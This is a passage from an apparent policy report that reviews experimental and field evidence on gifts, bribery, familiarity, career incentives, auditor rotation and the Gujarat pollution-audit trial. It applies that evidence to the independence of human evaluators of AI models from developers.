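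### Size limits, disclosure and pay

Many gift rules set a maximum value, on the assumption that small gifts do little harm. When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift to six tokens, nearly a third of the wage, decision makers favoured the giver less often, in 50% of cases compared with 68%. Romagnoli describes the published difference as a 22% fall in the likelihood of favouring the giver. In the appendix, the difference is 13 percentage points with a p-value of 0.099, which is weak support for the idea that small gifts are more powerful than large ones. The result does count against the assumption that influence grows steadily with value.

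One possible explanation, based on the model, is that decision makers had more reason to expect the large gift. Producers passed it along 92% of the time, compared with about 71% for the small one. An expected gift doesn't exceed the decision maker's expectations by much, so it does little for the giver. Malmendier and Schmidt also mention the possibility that a large gift is so obviously an attempt at influence that some people resist it. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, and the difference matters for AI. If the first is right, early access that every evaluator routinely receives should cause little gratitude, and withdrawing it should cause resentment.

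Malmendier and Schmidt report that a producer's gift raised that producer's share even when the gift was worth no more than it had cost. The share rose by 24 percentage points when the gift was worth exactly its cost and by 22 points when it was worth less.

In the disclosure treatment, clients could see which producer was able to give, whether that producer gave, and which product the decision maker chose, but they could not act on this information. In the 2012 data, decision makers chose the giver 65% of the time, compared with 68% when nothing was disclosed. In the larger dataset, the difference was 7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Letting clients punish the decision maker gave an almost identical result. When clients could punish but had only partial information, the gift was if anything more effective than with no disclosure.

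Disclosure may have reduced the worst favouritism. When the giver's product was 6 tokens worse, disclosure lowered the giver's share by 20 points (p = 0.056). Adding the threat of punishment should have strengthened this effect, but the reduction was then only 12 points, well within the range of chance. Both results are too uncertain to rely on.

The full-disclosure treatments show no sign that disclosure makes people feel freer to slant their advice, which Moore and colleagues had feared it would. But they are a limited test, because the client had no decision to make and so could not discount what the decision maker did. Malmendier and Schmidt essentially tested whether shame makes people behave better. When an AI evaluator declares a tie to a developer, readers can trust the report less or ask for a second one, and the experiment did not test how well either response works.

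The most effective remedy was to give the decision maker a stake in the client's outcome. Clients could offer her 10% of their profits, which cost them 5%. When they did, a gift no longer helped a producer whose product was 6 tokens worse, but only about a quarter of clients made the offer. Decision makers whose clients could have shared but didn't were especially willing to favour a giver, and bought the product that was 6 tokens worse in two thirds of cases. In the model, not sharing works like withholding a gift, so the decision maker gives the client's interests less weight.

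The experiment lends some support to a comparable scheme for AI evaluation, which might pay evaluators a bonus for flaws that someone else later confirms. The resentment result probably matters less here, because evaluators have little reason to expect a bonus from the public and would be unlikely to resent not getting one.

The laboratory evidence that people return favours is weaker for help than for cash gifts. In a well-known 2006 experiment by Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno, people who had received help were more likely to help in return, apparently out of gratitude. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity*, an attempt to repeat and extend that experiment, found no support for the idea that receiving help led to reciprocal behaviour, and found that neither gratitude nor a feeling of indebtedness was associated with such behaviour. One failed replication does not overturn the Munich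 results, which involve money and a direct choice between the giver and a competitor. But an engineer's patience with an evaluator's questions is more like help than like a cash gift.

### Bribes with fixed and changing partners

In the late 1990s the German federal government was introducing regular staff rotation in sensitive offices to guard against corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, found no earlier study of whether rotation worked, and tested it with students in Bonn. The paper appeared in a journal in 2004.

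In each of the game's 30 rounds, a "firm" meets an "official". The firm can offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, even if the official turns it down. If the official accepts, the firm loses the amount it offered and the official receives three times as much. The official then chooses between an honest option and a harmful one. The harmful option is better for the firm and slightly worse for the official, and it costs each of the 16 other people in the room 3 talers. The table shows the payoffs with no bribe and with a bribe of 6.

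| What happens | Firm | Official | Each of the 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest choice | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| No bribe, harmful choice | 56 | 30 | −3 |
| Official accepts 6, honest choice | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Official accepts 6, harmful choice | 48 | 48 | −3 |

The students never saw the words "bribe" or "official". Their instructions referred to player 1 and player 2, who chose between X and Y.

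An official who cares only about money should take the bribe and then make the honest choice, because that earns her 54 talers, compared with 48 if she returns the favour. A firm that foresees this should offer nothing. But if the same two people meet every round, the firm can stop paying an official who takes its money and gives nothing back. Returning the favour costs the official 6 talers, and a bribe of 6 talers is worth 18 to her. By the rule from the repeated game, she should return the favour if the next round matters to her at least a third as much as the present one.

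That rule assumes that players don't know which round is last, but the students knew there would be 30. If they had reasoned strictly backward from the last round, nobody would have paid a bribe in any round, even in fixed pairs. But firms in fixed pairs offered an average of 2.93 talers a round, and officials made the harmful choice 43.3% of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that a fixed term alone prevents favours.

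When Abbink redrew the pairs at random every round, firms' average offer fell by 44%, to 1.65 talers, and harmful choices fell by two thirds, to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour. They rejected offers about as often as before, so they were apparently willing to take the money and then make the honest choice.

Experience also affected the firms. In fixed pairs, a firm offered 3.43 talers more after the official made a harmful choice than after an honest one, as the theory would suggest. With changing partners, the difference was still 1.20 talers, although the next official was usually someone else. Firms that had met an honest official became less willing to try bribing the next one. If developers learn in the same way, an evaluator who doesn't respond to favours could make the next evaluator's job slightly easier.

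The students were not randomly assigned to fixed or changing partners, because Abbink took the fixed-pair results from an earlier experiment with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner. That experiment used the same software and nearly the same instructions, but the two groups of students could have differed in other ways. The samples were also small, with 18 fixed pairs and nine independent groups of changing partners. The differences were still statistically significant in one-sided tests, at the 5% level for offers and the 1% level for harmful choices.

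Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance of discovery, in which case both players lost everything they had earned and left the game. An official who accepted a bribe every round would have faced a risk of about 9% over the session. In the earlier experiment, adding this risk significantly reduced bribery, even though students tended to underestimate it. Harm to the other participants had almost no effect on bribery. For AI evaluation, this is some reason to prefer safeguards that raise the chance of exposure over appeals to the public interest.

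Earlier experiments left it unclear whether changing partners would make much difference. Abbink reviews experiments on public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Some found that people contributed more when they stayed with the same group, one found no difference, and one found that strangers contributed more. Rotation had a clear effect in Abbink's own game, perhaps because a bribe is easier to connect to a particular person than a contribution to a pot is.

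### When accepting means returning the favour

In Abbink's experiment, officials could take a bribe without doing anything in return. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour for any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but it reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted, and with it the number of harmful decisions.

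This seems to contradict Abbink, who found fewer and smaller offers and no change in rejections, but the difference in the rules may explain it. In Abbink's game, an official could keep the firm's money and still make the honest choice. When accepting meant committing to reciprocate, an official could stay honest only by rejecting the offer. Firms also had less reason to hold back, because an official who accepted could not keep the money without reciprocating.

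It is still odd that firms kept making offers that officials rarely accepted. Fišar and colleagues say that the pattern fits a "quantal response equilibrium", a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose less by them. An offer that will probably be refused is a mistake of this kind, and the firm loses little by it if a refusal costs little.

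Rotation reduced harmful decisions in both experiments, which is the most important result, but the experiments differed on whether it stopped the offers. A regulator that rotated AI evaluators and then counted invitations, free credits and dinners could conclude that nothing had changed, even if the evaluators had stopped responding to them. It could also see fewer offers and conclude that rotation had worked, even if the evaluators were still responding to those that remained. Comparing evaluators' findings would be more informative, for instance by having a second evaluator recheck a sample.

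### Why rotation leaves the gift effect in place

Rotation works by removing the prospect of future favours, and the Munich experiment had already removed it. Malmendier and Schmidt re-matched their students after every round, as Abbink did, and the producers never found out who had bought from them. A gift still doubled the giver's sales under this nearly ideal rotation.

Abbink's results show a smaller version of the same effect. With changing partners, firms made no offer in about two thirds of rounds. Officials rarely made the harmful choice without an offer, so the number of harmful choices implies that they returned roughly four in ten of the favours they were offered. Each time, they gave up 6 talers for someone they could not identify and who could not reward them later.

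The remaining bias was larger in Munich, probably because the decision maker lost nothing by favouring the giver. Whether AI evaluators are more like the decision makers or the officials depends on what they stand to lose by writing a lenient report. An evaluator who softens one adjective in a summary loses almost nothing and is unlikely to be noticed, but leaving out a serious failure could end a career if it came to light. The experiments suggest that rotation would do more to prevent serious omissions than softened wording, because an evaluator needs the promise of later favours to make a serious omission worth the risk.

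Schmidt told Romagnoli that in some areas it would be best to abolish gifts altogether. He asks his own students not to give him any, in case they sway his grading. An AI evaluator can also decline meals, travel and free subscriptions, but can't evaluate a model without access to it. A rule can at most entitle the evaluator to that access, so that it no longer depends on the developer's goodwill.

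### From students to evaluators

Most participants were undergraduates who earned modest sums in about an hour. In Munich the average was about €12.50, including a payment for turning up. Evaluators have professional standards, put their names on their reports, and can lose colleagues' trust if they are later found to have gone easy on a developer. This could make them more resistant to favours than the students were. But the favours they receive are worth far more than two tokens and may continue for years. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to evaluators.

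The direction of the effects is safer to apply to AI evaluation, though this still requires some care. In the Munich experiment, the gift was pure profit for the recipient and was designed to convey nothing about the product, which isolated the effect of the favour. Nearly every favour that a developer does for an evaluator also reveals something about the product, and early access to a model reveals a great deal. An evaluator who writes a more positive report after receiving better access may be returning a favour, or may have seen evidence that the model is safer than it first appeared.

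Social pressure is missing from the Munich experiment as well. *Rethinking Reciprocity*, by Malmendier and colleagues, distinguishes returning a favour because one wants to from returning it because of outside social considerations. The Munich producers never saw what the decision maker chose, so she had little reason to worry about their opinion of her. A developer, by contrast, reads the evaluator's whole report and may discuss it with the evaluator line by line, which is a reason to expect a stronger effect in practice.

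The students also could not become friends, because they did not know who they were dealing with, could not talk, and left after an hour. The experiments therefore test favours and the expectation of favours, which make up the repeated game, but not the friendships and shared outlook that cultural capture depends on.

Rotation in Abbink's experiment was also more thorough than any an AI regulator could arrange. Firms could not recognise an official they had met before, and nobody knew what other pairs were doing. Abbink acknowledges that real administrations cannot offer this anonymity. A developer always knows which organisation is testing its model, and developers can share information with each other, so rotation would probably reduce harmful decisions by less than two thirds.

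Rotation also caused no loss of knowledge in Abbink's experiment, because choosing between X and Y takes no experience. As Abbink points out, the data don't show how much rotation would add to training costs and salaries, or how much less officials would know about their current cases. An AI evaluator who is new to a developer would likewise start without the inside knowledge that helped METR at Anthropic.

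## Field studies of gifts, familiarity and career prospects

Doctors, factory auditors, plant inspectors and credit analysts may deal with the same companies for years, unlike the students in the laboratory experiments, and researchers can follow their decisions in existing records. But nobody assigned these professionals to companies at random, so it is hard to tell bias from ordinary differences between the people or companies involved.

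### How selection can look like capture

Suppose an agency inspects equal numbers of good plants, with 2 faults each, and bad plants, with 10 each. Every inspector finds and reports every fault. Managers of bad plants often ask for someone new, so the agency sends the same inspector back to 80% of the good plants but only 20% of the bad ones. Returning inspectors then report an average of 3.6 faults, and inspectors new to a plant report 8.4. Anyone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that familiarity makes inspectors report less than half of the faults.

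This is a selection effect, meaning the two groups already differed before familiarity could influence anyone. It could easily arise in AI evaluation, where a developer with strong safeguards might keep inviting the same evaluator because it has little to fear from the results. That evaluator's reports would be both favourable and correct.

Comparing each plant only with itself removes this distortion but leaves another. Plants tend to fix faults after an inspection, so inspectors find fewer on later visits. Returning inspectors appear only on later visits, so they would find fewer faults than newcomers even if familiarity had no effect. A fair test therefore compares returning inspectors with newcomers at the same point in the sequence of visits, such as a plant's third inspection.

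Selection can also hide capture. If the agency keeps sending the same inspectors to the most troubled plants, these inspectors may report more faults than newcomers despite being lenient.

Researchers have other ways to limit the problem, though none is as reliable as random assignment. They can compare two people who judge the same company at the same time, so that the company's real condition is the same for both. They can measure how much someone's decisions change after a gift, which removes any earlier difference. They can also check verdicts against later events that the person judging does not control, such as product recalls or debt defaults.

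### Meals and prescriptions

In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) examined whether American doctors prescribed more of a brand-name drug if its maker had bought them a meal. They matched records of industry payments with prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The data covered 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments connected with four drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pharmaceutical company-sponsored meals associated with higher prescription rates*.

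Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug chose it over its competitors more often. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs* gives odds ratios of 1.18 for a cholesterol drug, 1.52 and 1.70 for two blood pressure drugs, and 2.18 for an antidepressant. At an odds ratio of 2.18, a doctor who would otherwise have chosen the antidepressant for 2 patients in 100 would choose it for about 4 after the meal. Doctors who had more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates.

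DeJong and colleagues call this an association and do not claim that the meals caused the prescriptions. The main rival explanation is that sales representatives buy lunch for doctors who already prescribe the drug. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* acknowledges that companies may target heavy prescribers, but argues that gifts would still help maintain habits that suit the industry. That may be true, but this study does not test it. A meal also usually comes with a sales talk, so a doctor might prescribe more of a drug because of what they learned about it.

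*Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, which covered 667,278 physicians, found a stronger link between payments and prescriptions when the payment came from the drug's maker. This is some evidence against the explanation that some doctors like both expensive drugs and industry lunches, since that should make the link equally strong whoever paid. But a company that pays the doctors who already prescribe its drug most would produce the same pattern.

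*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* shows how much selection can matter. It compared 102,590 physicians, matching those who had received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 with similar ones who had not. In 2017, the paid physicians' patients made 57.8 more insulin claims per physician, but the paid physicians' claims had risen by only 2.4 more than the others' since 2016. About 96% of the gap therefore already existed in 2016, despite the matching.

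The smaller figure better estimates the effect of a payment, although it may be too low, because some payments early in 2016 could already have raised that year's claims and payments in previous years could have helped create the gap. The increase was still larger than chance would readily explain, so the study is some evidence that payments influence doctors, but much weaker evidence than the raw gap suggests.

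*Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a review of earlier studies, includes evidence on larger favours. In one study, doctors attended a company's symposium at a tourist destination with all expenses paid, and afterwards prescribed two of the company's drugs at about three times the previous rate. The doctors insisted that the trip had not influenced them. Their denial fits the theory of unconscious bias better than the Munich experiment did, where most participants admitted that gifts had swayed them. The review also reports that doctors who attended industry-paid lunches or dinners were not significantly more likely to ask their hospital to stock the company's drug.

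### Auditors who return to the same factory

Clothing, electronics and toy brands hire private auditors to check whether suppliers' factories employ children, underpay workers or lock fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

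Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before found 4% fewer, or about 0.3 of a violation. Factories improved by much more than this from one audit to the next. Compared with a factory's first audit, auditors found 0.9 fewer violations in the second, 2.2 fewer in the third and 2.8 fewer in the fourth. A study that ignored this trend could have mistaken it for leniency by returning auditors. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many times it had been audited, so the 4% difference is separate from this trend.

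Managers told Short and colleagues that the company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor. If so, the assignments were close to random for the purposes of this study. But this relies on the managers' account, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out an unmeasured factor. The statistical evidence is also only moderately strong (p = 0.03).

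The study does not identify why returning auditors found less. They may have grown fond of the factory's managers, or they may have rechecked known problems and missed new ones. Several managers at auditing firms said that returning staff could finish faster because they knew the site, which saves money but may also leave less time to search. Some of the additional violations that newcomers reported may also have been mistakes, since a count of violations does not show whether each one was correct.

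Other kinds of experience had the opposite effect. Auditors with more years at the auditing company found more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. Teams also found about one more violation for every seven additional courses their best-trained member had taken. An AI evaluator may similarly get better at testing models in general while getting worse at noticing new problems at a particular developer.

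Who paid for the audit had twice as large an effect as familiarity. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid. The brand nearly always decided who paid, and Short and colleagues' interviews suggested that brands did not base this decision on a factory's record. The difference could instead be because brands that leave suppliers to pay care less about the results, and auditors know it. The analysis controls for the brand's home country but not for the individual brand. Settling this would take an experiment that randomly assigns who pays, like the one economists ran with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

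### Inspectors and later recalls

An inspector may report fewer violations because the inspection was worse or because the plant was better. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) addressed this problem by examining whether US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants predicted later product recalls. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that recalls are a more objective measure because they are "hard to manipulate". The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years.

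In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball says that the result of an inspector's first visit to a plant was a good predictor of future recalls, but the results of repeat visits by the same inspector were much less useful. Repairs do not easily explain this, because a careful inspector would give a plant that had fixed its faults a better result and the plant would then have fewer recalls, so the result would still be a good predictor. Alternatively, the plants with repeat visits may have been more alike than plants in general, which would make it harder for any inspector to predict which of them would have recalls.

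The risk of recalls also rose with repeat visits, whatever the inspector had concluded. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that it was 57% higher after an inspector's third visit to the same firm. This is weaker evidence of complacency, because the FDA might send inspectors back more often to plants it worries about, and those plants would have more recalls anyway. There were also few third visits. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* counts 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones.

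INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, claims that rotation could prevent about 100 recalls a year, a 20% reduction. That forecast assumes that repeat visits cause the extra recalls. The finding about prediction is a better reason for concern. It applies to inspectors whom the plant does not pay, so government AI institutes could face the same problem even though developers do not pay them.

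The study also suggests a way to grade AI evaluators without first agreeing on the right answer. Researchers could record what each evaluator concluded before a model's release, then count the serious failures discovered afterwards. They would need many more evaluations than exist now, and would have to allow for widely used models having more opportunities to fail.

### Years spent covering one company

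Credit ratings resemble AI evaluations more closely than factory audits do. A company asks an agency for a rating. A small team of analysts meets the company's managers, reviews information and proposes a rating to a committee. The agency then tells the company the rating and the reasons for it before publishing. Until 2010, American disclosure rules let companies give the agencies private information that they could not share selectively with most other outsiders.

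Fracassi, Petry and Tate (2016), in *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?*, collected ratings of 1,721 American firms by Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's between 2000 and 2011. They compared analysts at different agencies who rated the same firm in the same quarter. An improving firm should look better to all of them, so its improvement cannot explain why one analyst is more generous than another.

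Each additional year that an analyst had covered a firm was associated with a rating about a tenth of a notch more favourable. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BBB to BBB+, so ten years of coverage would add about one step. How long the agency had rated the firm made little difference. The auditors in Short and colleagues' study also all worked for the same company, so both results concern individuals' familiarity with the party they assess. If this also holds in AI evaluation, an organisation might reduce the bias by changing the staff who deal with a developer while keeping its records and knowledge of that developer.

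A more favourable rating may still be accurate, so Fracassi and colleagues also tested accuracy. They scored how well ratings identified the firms that later defaulted, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is the best possible. Over one year, ratings by the quarter of analysts who had covered their firms longest scored 0.52, compared with 0.66 for the quarter with the shortest coverage. Over two to five years the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. These scores compare different sets of firms, but a further test compared analysts covering the same firm in the same calendar quarter, measuring accuracy by later changes in the firm's borrowing costs. It also found that accuracy fell with time spent covering the firm.

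If companies complain about harsh analysts and agencies move them elsewhere, the analysts who stay will be the generous ones, even if nobody's judgement drifts. Agencies may also prefer to promote lenient analysts. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. They also found that analysts who were accurate without being overly negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. An AI evaluation organisation that depends on developers' goodwill could similarly favour its more agreeable staff, without any developer asking it to.

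### Analysts who hope for a better job

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to work for firms they had rated. Using a difference-in-differences design, they measured how the gap between an analyst's ratings and another agency's ratings of the same firm changed before the analyst moved. If the firm had simply become safer, the other agency's rating should also have improved, leaving the gap about the same.

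Analysts gave their future employers inflated credit ratings before switching jobs. They did not inflate their ratings of other firms, which counts against general optimism as the explanation. Market measures of the hiring firms' credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. But the analysts may not have traded leniency for a job. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company may be keener to work there, and the company may be keener to hire them. An inflated rating does the same harm to the people who rely on it whether or not the analyst was sincere.

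Job prospects can also make analysts more accurate. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, linked the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (debt backed by pools of loans such as mortgages). About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals of the kind Moody's rated. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected the original ratings. A separate team made these corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records.

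An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than others rating similar products at the same time was 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks, an increase of 5.5 percentage points on a chance of about 7%. Accurate analysts may simply be more talented, so Kempf also examined how the same analysts' accuracy changed when their job prospects did. One test used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and the other used the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different kinds of securities. In both tests, a one standard deviation increase in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

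Kempf also found signs of capture. General optimism did not improve an analyst's chances of a bank job, but optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. ProMarket reports that, in their last year at Moody's, departing analysts became less accurate when rating their future employers' securities.

These results are easy to reconcile with those of Cornaggia and colleagues. An analyst who hopes for a job somewhere in banking has a reason to do good work, but one who hopes to join a particular bank has a reason to go easy on that bank. In a 2017 version of the paper, Kempf notes the same split in other studies, which tend to find capture when they look only at people who had dealt directly with their future employer, and the opposite when they include everyone who changed jobs. For example, patent examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire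 them, whereas tougher lawyers at the US financial regulator are more likely to get jobs at private law firms.

Kempf's main result is based on ranking Moody's analysts against each other in the years before and during the financial crisis. Ratings of securitised debt were badly inflated overall in those years, so even the most accurate analyst could have been far too lenient.

Kempf argues that a broad ban on moving to banks might lower the quality of ratings, and that a ban covering only the banks an analyst has recently rated would do less harm. This distinction may be hard to apply in AI, where few companies build the most advanced models. An experienced evaluator may have tested models from most of them within a few years, so even a narrow ban could cover nearly every developer they might want to join.

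The incentive to be accurate may also be weaker in AI. Banks could see which analysts' ratings had needed correcting, but nobody keeps such a record for AI evaluators. A developer can see that an evaluator found a clever way past its monitoring, as METR did at Anthropic, but can't readily tell which evaluators have missed something. Evaluators who hope for a job with a developer may therefore try harder to find impressive flaws without being any more careful about their overall verdict.

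### Matching the findings to AI evaluation

The table matches each finding to one of the five ties and judges how closely its setting resembles AI evaluation.

| Finding | Tie | Resemblance to AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors prescribe more of a drug after its maker buys them a meal | Money, in the form of small gifts | Weak, because doctors write no report on the company and can prescribe the drug without its help |
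| Auditors find fewer violations when the factory pays | Money | Close for evaluators who charge developers, but weak for those who refuse fees |
| Returning auditors find fewer violations | Personal friendship, or habit | Moderate, because auditors visit in person but mostly answer yes-or-no questions |
| Inspectors' repeat visits predict recalls less well | Personal friendship, or habit | Moderate for government institutes, although FDA inspectors have a legal right to enter plants |
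| Analysts become more generous the longer they cover a firm | Personal friendship, or habit | Close, because analysts meet managers privately and have wide discretion |
| Analysts inflate the ratings of firms they later join | Career prospects | Close, because developers need the same skills as evaluators |
| Analysts become more accurate as their chances of a bank job rise | Career prospects | Moderate, because developers have no comparable record of evaluators' accuracy |

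The 4% effect among factory auditors might underestimate the effect of familiarity on AI evaluators. A factory auditor can check whether a fire exit is locked, but an AI evaluator has to judge how much a strange answer matters, which leaves more room for sympathy. Evaluators may be less swayed by sympathy when their names are on their reports.

Many AI evaluators depend on developers mainly for access, but none of the studies isolates the effect of that dependence. The closest comparison is with credit analysts, who received private information from the companies they rated, but the studies do not separate the influence of this information from the influence of fees, friendship or job prospects.

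Shared outlook is almost as poorly studied. Short and colleagues found that mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. All-female teams reported nearly as many as mixed ones, and the small difference between those two could easily be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that people with different backgrounds notice different things, and weak support for choosing AI evaluators from varied backgrounds. Gender is also a poor substitute for what evaluators believe about AI.

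## Field studies of rotation, random assignment and changed payment

The field studies described so far mostly compared people who happened to have closer ties to a company with people who didn't. Researchers can test a safeguard more directly by changing who does the checking, or who pays for it, and seeing whether the reports change. The Indian state of Gujarat let economists do this with pollution auditors in a randomised trial. The evidence on rotating loan officers, accountants and customs officers is less certain, because it comes mostly from rules that institutions adopted for their own reasons.

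### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The system's rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably writing down readings they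 had never taken.

With the regulator's help, the economists tested a different system on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit of this kind. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
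- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same places, and the colleges never audited these plants themselves.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

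Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports under each system with a second team's measurements. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
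| Back-check readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

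Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, where the plant had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come merely from honest firms volunteering for the trial.

This trial is the best evidence from any trade that changing the terms on which checkers work can make their reports more accurate. However, it mainly tests a remedy for deliberate false reporting, not for unconscious bias. Duflo and colleagues present their results as a test of whether auditors with close ties to clients can still respond to incentives. But random assignment also broke up many of those ties, so the trial can't show how auditors would have responded to the new incentives if they had kept their old clients.

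### Cleaner reports and cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL, the research network they belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

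Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This is probably because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off power in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded it by less than 50%.

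The same would probably be true of AI developers. An accurate evaluation might embarrass a developer, but it is unlikely to change what the developer releases unless a regulator, customer or insurer acts on it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions.

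### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the comparison with the old system measures only their combined effect. To measure each effect separately, the researchers would have needed a group of plants for each change and more groups for the combinations. They judged that 473 plants were too few for this.

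The effect of each part may also depend on the others. If a central fund pays a flat fee but plants still choose their auditors, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it would bring them more work. If the regulator assigns auditors but nobody rechecks their readings, a plant can pay its auditor privately for a good report. If someone rechecks readings but plants do the hiring, an honest auditor may have trouble finding clients. Trials of each part alone might therefore find little effect, even if the whole package worked very well.

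The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no similar jump under the old system. The bonus is the obvious explanation, but the researchers also showed auditors their first-year scores, which could have made them more careful, and more audit firms took part in the second year.

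The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Among plants under the old system, auditors were more accurate if the colleges had recently back-checked another of their clients, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too. Higher pay alone probably did not produce the improvement. Extra income would have helped a firm do better work for all its clients, but firms were more accurate only where the new rules applied. Without back-checks, firms could also have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

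The old rules included a kind of rotation, with a limit of three years, but plants could choose the next auditor. The limit evidently did not keep auditors honest under those conditions, since almost a third of readings were false reports of compliance. This supports the doubt that auditors who have to find new clients will guard their reputation for accuracy.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and got it only in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be "double-checked for accuracy". *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports that Gujarat introduced random assignment and set fees. As of 2019, however, officials were still reading through the audit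 reports themselves, and nobody was repeating measurements on site.

Gujarat's regulator gave no public reason for leaving out the back-checks, the part of the system that makes a private deal between plant and auditor risky. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have influenced the decision. The 80% reduction comes from a trial that included back-checks, so it is not an estimate of what the later system achieved.

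Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. Neither state had an existing body of outside auditors or a court order supporting the scheme. In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules that assign auditors to projects at random. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, points out that a government officer's report overrides an auditor's if they conflict, and that the rules do not require the audits to be published. Random selection protects auditors from the companies they check, but it does not stop an official from setting aside an unwelcome finding.

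### From chimneys to AI models

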